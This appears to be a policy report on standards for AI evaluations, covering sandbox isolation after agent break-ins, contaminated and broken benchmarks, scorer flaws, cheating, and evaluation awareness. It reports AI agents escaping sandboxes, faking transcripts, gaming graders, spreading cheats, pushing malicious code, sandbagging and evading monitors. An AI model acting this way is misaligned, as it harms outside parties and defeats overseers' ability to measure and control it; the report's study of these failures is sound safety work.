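OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and all training and use of the research model. It also removed Artifactory from the environment where its agents work and required virtual machines for every run there. Its new rules forbid high-risk tests from reaching the internet, even indirectly, and require two separate layers of network controls around them.

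OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) requires such monitoring for all evaluations that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is still building tools to shut runs down automatically.

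OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques after studying this incident closely, so the monitors may do worse against an attack that looks different.

### Three requirements an inspector could check

The incident suggests how to word requirements for three of the layers. The 30 minutes in the last row comes from OpenAI's new rule.

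| Layer | Requirement | Inspector's check |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | No program in the sandbox, and no service that it can use, shall have a route to the internet | Try to contact a server under the inspector's control, first from the sandbox and then from each service. Repeat after every change of configuration |
| Separation between agents | No run shall be able to read what another run has written or use its credentials | Write a random string wherever one run can write, including file and folder names, and search for it from a second run. Try the first run's credentials there too |
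| Alerts and shutdown | Staff shall pause an evaluation within 30 minutes of a severe alert unless they have established that the alert is false | Set off a harmless alert without warning and time the response. Then look for programs that are still running and credentials that still work |

The network check would probably have exposed the faulty configuration in Anthropic's tests within minutes. For OpenAI's tests, the important condition is that no service the agents can use has a route to the internet. An inspector could not have tested for unknown flaws in Artifactory, but they would have been much less useful to the agents if Artifactory had had no such route.

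This rule requires the laboratory to load every package and file in advance. If it forgets one, it may create another impossible task. On May 12, an agent wrote the first post on the earlier message board to request a missing file.

The separation requirement specifies the result and lets the laboratory choose the method. OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory would have met a rule that only banned shared credentials, but agents still found a way to leave notes there.

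The alert requirement is the hardest to assess. An inspector can time a pause, but the failure on June 27 was an error of judgement by staff, who saw the alert, traced its cause and let the run continue. Pausing runs by default reduces the need for good judgement under pressure. It will also interrupt some harmless runs, and staff who see many false alerts may become too quick to dismiss them.

### What a clean record is worth

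A laboratory may also point to its record. Suppose it has completed 300 runs without a breach. If the runs are independent and each has the same chance p of a breach, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest breach rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The breach rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%. (The two-sided Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit of 1.3%.) As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so a laboratory would need around 3,000 clean runs to lower it to 0.1%. Even that may be too high for large evaluations, since one with 20,000 agents would have about 20 breaches at that rate.

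The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and they are not if agents share information. Suppose the 300 agents work in 10 groups of 30, and each agent's discoveries soon reach the rest of its group. The laboratory then has closer to 10 trials than 300, and its clean record is consistent with a breach rate of up to 26% per group. If all 300 share a message board, there is only one trial, and the limit is 95%. The July incident followed this pattern. After one agent posted a working technique against Hugging Face, hundreds of others stopped their own work and joined in.

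A clean record covers only the breaches that somebody noticed. If monitoring catches half of them, the 1% limit becomes 2%. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* came out of a review that Anthropic began after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents, but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as those four.

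The laboratory must also define a breach before it starts counting breaches. When an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, Anthropic disclosed the incident and rated it low severity. Another company might have left a similar incident out of its record. A record of earlier models' breaches may also be a poor guide to a newer model. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one training run for its research model.

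### Sandboxes with deliberate holes

Because breaches of a good sandbox are rare, developers can learn faster by leaving holes in it on purpose and counting how often a model uses them. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the November release of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had tested this way. The model used credentials or files from outside the weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

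These figures measure how often a model takes advantage of an opening that the testers have left for it, not how often it could break out of a sound sandbox or would leave one in ordinary use. To estimate how often models would leave sandboxes in ordinary use, a laboratory would also need to know how common such openings are. If one real sandbox in 100 had a similar opening and the models behaved as they did in the test, 100,000 runs would produce about 31 cases with Mythos 5.2 and 390 with Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 is a big improvement on Mythos 5, but it differs from Opus 5.5 by only two scenarios in a thousand, which could easily be chance.

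The result also depends on what the testers count as a failure. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help with the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misaligned behaviour much less often than earlier models did. A standard would have to state whether reaching outside is itself a failure or the model must also misuse what it finds. For an inspection of the sandbox, reaching outside should be enough, because the barrier has failed whatever the model does next.

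O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tested simple remedies, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report holes. These reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%, which would bring a rate of 25% down to 1%. Laboratories should use them because they are easy to implement, but they cannot replace a barrier because they only work if the model follows its instructions.

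### Isolation and realism

Strict isolation can lower a model's score because it removes resources a real attacker would have, such as web search and reports of newly disclosed software flaws.

UK AISI used to allow internet access by default in its hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, with this access, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

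Internet access can also make a score too high. OpenAI found that most cheating in its training and tests consisted of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code. A high score from a model with open internet access might therefore reflect its ability to search more than its ability to hack.

A reasonable compromise is to use simulated targets and a frozen copy of the web and the software packages that the tasks need, saved on a stated date. The copy should have no live connection to the internet. An OpenAI web cache could fetch live content for some runs, and in May agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face.

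The laboratory can then estimate how much isolation lowers the model's score. Model X completed 34 of its 116 tuning tasks (29%) with no internet. Suppose it completes 41 (35%) with a frozen copy. The six-point difference suggests that the isolated score understates what the model could do for a real attacker, and the report should give both figures. Even the higher figure may be too low, since a frozen copy leaves out anything published after its date.

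A laboratory should decide how much realism to give up based on the model and the test. A test of chemistry questions needs less isolation than a test of hacking, and a weak model needs less than a strong one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's own incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. When testing a highly capable model with its safeguards off, a laboratory should therefore accept the less realistic test, because it can allow for an artificially low score by setting a stricter threshold but can't undo a break-in at another company.

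## Making sure the score measures the ability

A score can be wrong even in a sealed sandbox. The answers may have been in the model's training data, the task may be impossible, the scorer may accept wrong answers, or the agent may find a solution that somebody left in the sandbox.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test, and the scorer should report success if and only if the agent has solved the task. The paper turns these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed scoring, and none met every criterion for reporting.

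### Questions that leaked into training data

Contamination means that a model's training data contained test questions or their answers. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text and code, so a published test can accidentally end up in the training data. The model may then pass the test from memory.

This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model reads a bug report and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released the set in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's check for contamination, in which GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to get details of each task from another model, and a third model judged how much GPT-5 had obtained. All the models OpenAI examined, from OpenAI, Anthropic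 and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Google's model could do so from a task's identification number alone.

A model that can recite a task has seen it before, but the recitation doesn't show how many points the model gained as a result. A model may also remember enough to pass without being able to recite anything. Success on tasks that should be almost impossible is stronger evidence that memory raised the score, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that the developers had added the parameter to the software around version 4.1.

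A standard could require laboratories to keep the tasks used to produce a reported score unpublished, and to run a recitation test on any that are already public.

### NIST's sequestered tests

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, launched in July 2026, keeps its test data secret. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes two ways to take part. A data provider supplies an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it. A model provider accepts the participation agreement and submits a model that works with NIST's programming interface. NIST (2026) tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, and publishes their names and scores. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects both data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material.

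The programme began with three tasks. In 641 trials, a model judges whether a measurement shows one, two or no quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. In 10,000 trials, it checks whether a list of genetic variants matches an image of part of a genome. In 3,000 trials, it decides whether three frames from a video show a public safety event. None of the tasks involves agents or dangerous abilities, so for now AITE is more useful as an example of how to keep test data secret than as a test of frontier risks.

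Secrecy makes outside scrutiny difficult. NIST's *AITE Test Results* reports that an unnamed example model had an average error rate of 56% on the genome task, plus or minus about one percentage point. The measure weights false positives and missed detections equally, so random guessing should give about 50%, and the model did slightly but clearly worse. It may have misread the images, the instructions may have been misleading, or some of the expert labels may have been wrong. Outsiders can't tell which because they can't see the questions.

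An independent auditor could inspect secret tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish the number of errors it finds. The laboratory could also release a random sample of the tasks each year and replace those with new ones. Both would cost money, but audits of public benchmarks suggest that unexamined tasks contain many errors.

### Tasks that nobody can solve as written

Suppose 35 of the 100 tasks in a test are impossible. A model that solves 39 tasks scores 39%, but that is 60% of the 65 solvable ones. A second model solves 33, or 51% of the solvable tasks, and gets the scorer to pass 12 of the impossible ones. It scores 45% and ranks above the better model. Any pass on an impossible task is evidence of cheating or a faulty scorer, so an evaluator who knows which tasks are impossible should report those passes separately. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra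 (2026) argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

Faulty tasks are common enough to affect scores. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. If all 82 tasks were impossible, a model could score at most 84% without cheating, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

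OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% were unsolvable. These estimates are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks with tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

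*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded another 89, or 66% in total. The share of tasks that had been giving wrong scores is probably lower, since many repairs changed only the files that run the tests.

Task authors usually check that their own reference solution passes. This is necessary but not sufficient, because a solution can pass by using a name that only its author would have chosen. Dan and colleagues added a better check for rewritten descriptions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, wrote code from the new description alone, and the rewrite counted only if that code passed the hidden tests. Their 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 suspect tasks, or about two hours per task. A standard could reasonably require this check for short tasks, but it would be very expensive for tasks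 that take an expert weeks.

The fault may also lie in the tools the agent is given. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) corrected an office task in which the agent had to find the person with the fewest or most assignments using a search tool that returned only five results at a time. Tasks can also break after release. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, which lowered one agent's score on them by 28 percentage points. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) proposes maintaining benchmarks like software, with AI agents that collect evidence of faults and draft repairs for people to review. Laboratories should rerun the reference solutions before each evaluation. If every model fails a task that looks easy, laboratories should check the task before drawing conclusions about the models.

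### Scorers that accept wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much faulty scoring could raise a result. In their experiments, an agent that did nothing scored higher than a GPT-4o agent on a test of airline customer service.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success when a customer asks for something impossible | A do-nothing agent scores 38% |
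| SWE-Lancer, programming | The agent can overwrite the hidden tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the data | Scores about 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench, hacking | The scorer looks for an attack command in a log without checking that it ran | Scores 32.5 points too high |
| WebArena, web browsing | The scorer ignores irrelevant extra text, and its AI judge accepts some empty replies | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |

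Newer benchmarks have similar problems. *Veritas* (2026) took the correct solutions to 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, and removed one piece from each. In 36 tasks, the incomplete solution still received full marks. Another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, uses an AI model as the judge. On 72 of 500 tasks, the judge changed its verdict when it was given the same answer again, and on 47 it rejected a correct answer that was worded differently. The evidence is strong because the audit counted a fault only after running an example that produced the wrong score. The audit shows that the scorers can fail, but it did not measure how often real agents benefited.

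Requirements that catch these faults are relatively easy to write. Before an evaluation, the scorer shall fail an empty answer, an agent that does nothing, and a solution with an essential piece missing. It shall pass several correct solutions that differ from the reference. A scorer that is an AI model shall give the same verdict when it is given the same answer again. An inspector can run all these checks without testing a frontier model.

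### Agents that find the answer

An agent can also cheat a scorer that works well on honest answers. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US center then called CAISI, reported a search of its old test records for cheating. They distinguished "solution contamination", in which an agent gets information that gives away the answer, from "grader gaming", in which it satisfies the scorer without doing the intended task. Both count as cheating even when no stated rule forbids them, because they still spoil the measurement.

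CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the search for cheating. Three AI models read each transcript, along with a list of known tricks, examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and an average of 5 or more counted as a detection. People then checked every successful case in the published results.

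| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 tasks from hacking competitions | Finding answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Reading newer versions of the code, which contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks or writing code only to satisfy the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version with 15 tasks | Crashing a server by other means instead of exploiting the specified weakness | 4.8% |

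These rates are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed some cases. They are also averages across models. All five cases of grader gaming that CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified were by o4-mini, and they made up 1% of that model's runs. Failed attempts were much more common. For example, every model tried to guess the secret answer to at least one Cybench task, but this never worked. Failed attempts do not raise the score, but they suggest that a model would use a working loophole if it found one.

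A later study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. When the instructions didn't forbid cheating, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. They passed by cheating in about 15% of runs, roughly 50 times CAISI's rate for Cybench. The higher rate probably reflects both newer models and a test environment with more ways to cheat, since some agents found the answers in the evaluation system's own files.

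Clear rules reduce cheating but do not eliminate it. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, models in UK AISI's hacking tests rarely admitted cheating.

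Scores are also hard to correct after cheating is found. Dan and colleagues caught a model copying published solutions from GitHub, a code-hosting site, on 351 tasks that it passed. When they blocked GitHub, the model still passed 237 of those tasks. Counting all 351 as successes would have overstated the model's ability, but counting them all as failures would have understated it even more. The laboratory should close the loophole and rerun the tasks.

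CAISI recommends that evaluators:

- review transcripts with AI tools and give those tools the intended solutions;
- share transcripts, or at least a representative sample if some tasks have to stay secret;
- close loopholes, for instance by removing leaked answers and adding tests that the agent can't see;
- state the rules clearly, include only those they intend to enforce, and count violations as failures;
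- specify for each benchmark which tools and internet access an agent may have.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* shows why the last point matters. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it learned of the difference only by reading their transcripts. It now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in hacking tests to package installation and approved sites.

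Transcript review works only if the transcripts are accurate, and in July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents falsified theirs. Scoring should therefore not depend on anything the agent can alter. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the scorer ran in the agent's sandbox, so an agent could get full marks by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". The new version copies only the agent's code changes into a fresh sandbox and scores them there. A standard could require this for any coding test.

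### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent that behaves well alone may cheat after seeing another agent do so. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the visible tests required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task.

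Most of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some agents cheated without being given an example. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. A harmless-looking explanation of the scoring can therefore change the score, so laboratories should include the exact wording of their instructions in the test specification.

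Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. This may be because even a rejected cheat shows other agents a method that works. In another experiment, a warning from an honest agent reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. But when a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

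Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%). But the difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and no agent in the large networks cheated on a second problem.

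The experiments are good evidence that cheating can spread, but weaker evidence of how often it starts in ordinary work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

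For a claim about a single agent, the laboratory can keep runs separate so that agents can't copy one another. For a claim about a team, it should test the whole team and accept work only after it passes hidden tests. The same unusual trick in several transcripts is a sign that agents have shared it. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid has not tested this.

### Planting impossible tasks on purpose

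Vaid could measure cheating easily because nobody could honestly pass the faulty tests. Laboratories could plant similarly impossible tasks in their own evaluations. Evaluators would know about these tasks from the start, without the expensive audit often needed to find impossible tasks in ordinary benchmarks, and a pass would indicate cheating, a leaked answer or a faulty scorer. According to CAISI's *Background*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic used impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in most cases.

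A small number of planted tasks can miss occasional cheating. A model that passes none of the 35 impossible tasks in the earlier example could still have a true rate of successful cheating as high as 8%, by the same calculation used for clean sandbox runs.

The main objection to deliberately planting impossible tasks is safety. CyberScoop reported that UK AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system. The trouble at OpenAI in July 2026 also began mostly with agents on impossible tasks. Planting such tasks in a hacking test recreates the conditions that led to these incidents. They are much safer in coding tests that have a short time limit and no route to the internet.

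Planted tasks can also give misleading results. A model with no honest way to succeed has more reason to cheat, so it probably cheats more often on these tasks than on ordinary ones. Models may learn to recognise the planted tasks and behave well only on those. If the laboratory gives credit for not completing them, an agent that does nothing will look honest, as one did on τ-bench. The laboratory should give credit only if the agent identifies the actual fault.

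On balance, planting some impossible tasks in well-isolated coding tests is worthwhile, provided the laboratory leaves them out of the ability score. For the model in the example, the report would give the score on solvable tasks (39 of 65, or 60%), how many of the 35 impossible tasks the model passed, and in how many of those 35 it correctly reported the fault.

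## When the model recognises that it is being tested

A model shows evaluation awareness when it judges, correctly or not, that it is being tested. This affects the reliability of behavioural tests most, such as whether a model stays in its sandbox or tells users the truth, because the model can behave well until the test ends, just as a driver who normally speeds can keep to the limit during a driving test. Capability tests are less affected, because spotting a test doesn't give a model the ability to do something difficult, such as break into a network.

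A model could, however, deliberately score below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In the earlier 35% example, a model could avoid the extra security by failing some tasks on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of Mythos 5.1, states that monitoring of internal use found no sandbagging. This is only mildly reassuring, because deliberate failure can look just like ordinary failure. In December 2025, UK AISI published an exercise that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

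Recognising a test can also raise a model's ability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. Evaluators can treat that as cheating and rerun the tasks, but they have no such remedy when a model recognises a test and simply behaves well.

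### Saying, believing and acting

People often use "evaluation awareness" to cover three separate things. A model may say that it could be in a test, believe this without saying so, or act differently because of the belief.

A model's statements that it may be in a test are the easiest sign to count, because evaluators can search its written reasoning for them. Before Mythos 5.2 was released, UK AISI tested its alignment, meaning whether it reliably follows the goals people intended for it. The model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. It may have been confident that it was being tested in far fewer runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon stated outright that the evaluator was reading its reasoning. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported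 in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

The number of times a model says it is being tested can change even if it recognises tests just as often. Claude Mythos Preview commented on being in a test about 30% more often than Opus 4.6. According to the notes in *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them.

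Researchers look for beliefs a model doesn't state by examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. According to akulakov's *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, Anthropic used tools that translate activations into words and found that, in about 29% of test sessions, Mythos Preview represented the situation as a test without saying so. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the activations of another model, Sonnet 5, largely distinguished tests from real use. A model may therefore recognise a test without mentioning it.

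According to the Mythos 5.2 system card, recognising a test changed the model's behaviour in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figures for the earlier models Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the change in behaviour. The objection is fair, because readers need to know whether the model would have behaved worse without this awareness, and by how much.

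The 96%, 29% and 43% can't be compared, because they come from different tests and count different things.

### Why written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) is about monitors, which are usually AI models that read another model's actions and reasoning to stop it before it does harm. Its technical companion, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

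One such property is that models need to write their thoughts down. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any working. The best earlier model could do this only with problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when testers tell them to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use. A model that can solve a hard problem without writing down its reasoning can presumably also notice a test without mentioning it, so counting the statements would underestimate how often models recognise tests.

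UK AISI also had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. If some refusals happened because the model suspected a test, the rate in real use could be higher. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and UK AISI still considers monitoring useful.

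### Changing the belief and watching the behaviour

An experiment can measure the effect of awareness by changing only whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic did this in Mythos Preview by inhibiting the activations associated with being in a test. According to akulakov, the model then cooperated with misuse and deceived somewhat more often. This suggests that awareness had made the model look slightly better than it was. The result isn't conclusive, because inhibiting these activations may also disturb something else, such as the model's general caution.

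A simpler method is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line to the start of the instructions: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%. (Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards; see *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz, 2026.) The line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, a test that revealed its purpose this clearly would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating rate on this task about fivefold.

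Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a difference in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models handled these decisions worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model the correct objective of the evaluation raised success substantially and giving it an incorrect one lowered success, but telling it only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. The gap was largest for models that most often stated a wrong objective. For example, an agent that treats a test as a measure of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use.

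These two results are probably compatible. The line that peralice added strongly hints at the objective by stating that the benchmark measures behaviour, while the bare statement in OpenAI's experiment gave no such hint. If this is right, evaluators should record both whether the model suspects a test and what it infers the test is for.

A model can also wrongly conclude that it is being tested. In the July 2026 incident at UK AISI, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software used by real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore advises evaluators to count bad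 behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real. This seems right, because a model that makes this mistake in a test can also make it in real use.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the reason was training or awareness of the test.

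### A thousand clean runs

If a model commits no violations in 1,000 runs, its true violation rate is probably below 0.3%, by the calculation used earlier for clean sandbox records. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, only 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and 40 clean runs are consistent with a violation rate of up to about 7%.

The 7% is a worst case, because it treats the other 960 runs as worthless. How much they are worth depends on r, the violation rate when the model suspects a test divided by the rate when it doesn't. The 1,000 runs are then worth about 40 + 960r unsuspecting runs, and the upper limit is roughly

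3 / (40 + 960r)

The table borrows two values of r from peralice's experiment, purely as an illustration.

| Effect of suspicion on violations | r | Worth in unsuspecting runs | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| As for Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%) | 0.93 | 933 | 0.3% |
| As for Fable 5.2 (34% to 7%) | 0.21 | 238 | 1.3% |
| Prevents every violation | 0 | 40 | 7% |

If suspicion makes a model behave worse, as it might when the model guesses the wrong objective, r is above 1 and the clean record is stronger evidence than it looks. A high recognition rate therefore doesn't invalidate a test by itself. But without an estimate of r, the laboratory can't say where its limit lies between 0.3% and 7%.

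Even the 7% limit may be too low. If the model silently suspected a test in 12 of the remaining 40 runs, only 28 are left and the limit rises to 10%. The runs without suspicion are also not a random sample. Mythos Preview showed clear awareness mainly in the most extreme scenarios, so these runs are probably the milder ones, in which the model had less temptation to misbehave. Running more tests would be expensive. If the model suspects nothing in 4% of runs, a laboratory would need 25,000 runs to get 1,000 without suspicion.

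### What a standard could require

A standard could require laboratories to report how often the model recognises a test, draw tasks from real use, compare the results with deployed behaviour, and examine the model's activations. Only the realism of tasks has a check that two laboratories could run today and might agree on. The other three requirements have no accepted method of measurement.

A laboratory could report how often the model mentioned being tested, state the exact rule for counting mentions, and give separate violation rates for runs with and without a mention. However, a developer can lower the mention rate by training the model not to mention tests, which hides the belief without removing it. Such training would also destroy useful evidence because, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out, much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning.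 A standard should therefore require laboratories to report the mention rate but set no maximum, and it should require developers to disclose any training that discouraged such mentions.

UK AISI built a tool that simulates a realistic deployment to test whether Claude models would sabotage safety research. Models could hardly distinguish the resulting transcripts from records of the institute's own staff using Claude Code, a programming agent, according to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026*. They judged the new transcripts less test-like than those from the standard version of the tool in 74% of pairs. A standard could require developers to check whether models can tell test transcripts from real ones. It could also state how many transcripts to use, because a result of 50% correct on only 100 transcripts has a margin of error of ten percentage points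 either way.

Real users' records are private, and they rarely contain the dangerous situations that evaluators most want to test. A model may still recognise a realistic simulated office as a test if it contains an unguarded weapons file. Laboratories can reduce the problem by starting from their own staff's records and changing as little as possible, but this helps less as the scenario becomes more extreme.

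**Comparison with deployed behaviour.** Hsu and Arnesen calculate the gap between a model's success in a test and its success in real decisions that involve a comparable distinction. OpenAI is starting to track this gap. This comparison is the most direct of the four checks, but the evidence arrives after people have begun to use the model, and usually only the developer can see it. A monitor also has to review about 30,000 responses to catch a failure that occurs once in 10,000, by the rule of thumb for clean runs.

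Internal use before release can supply some of this evidence in time. An earlier model's gap may also help, but Fable 5.1 and 5.2 reacted so differently to the same sentence that applying one model's correction to the next would be risky. Deciding which real decisions are comparable is the hardest part to standardise, and two assessors could easily disagree.

**Activations.** Examining the model's activations is the only one of the four requirements that directly checks for an unstated belief that it is being tested. Outside evaluators usually can't do this because they have no access to the model's internals. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that they need this access, including the ability to alter activations during a test. A standard could grant this access to an accredited laboratory working on the developer's premises.

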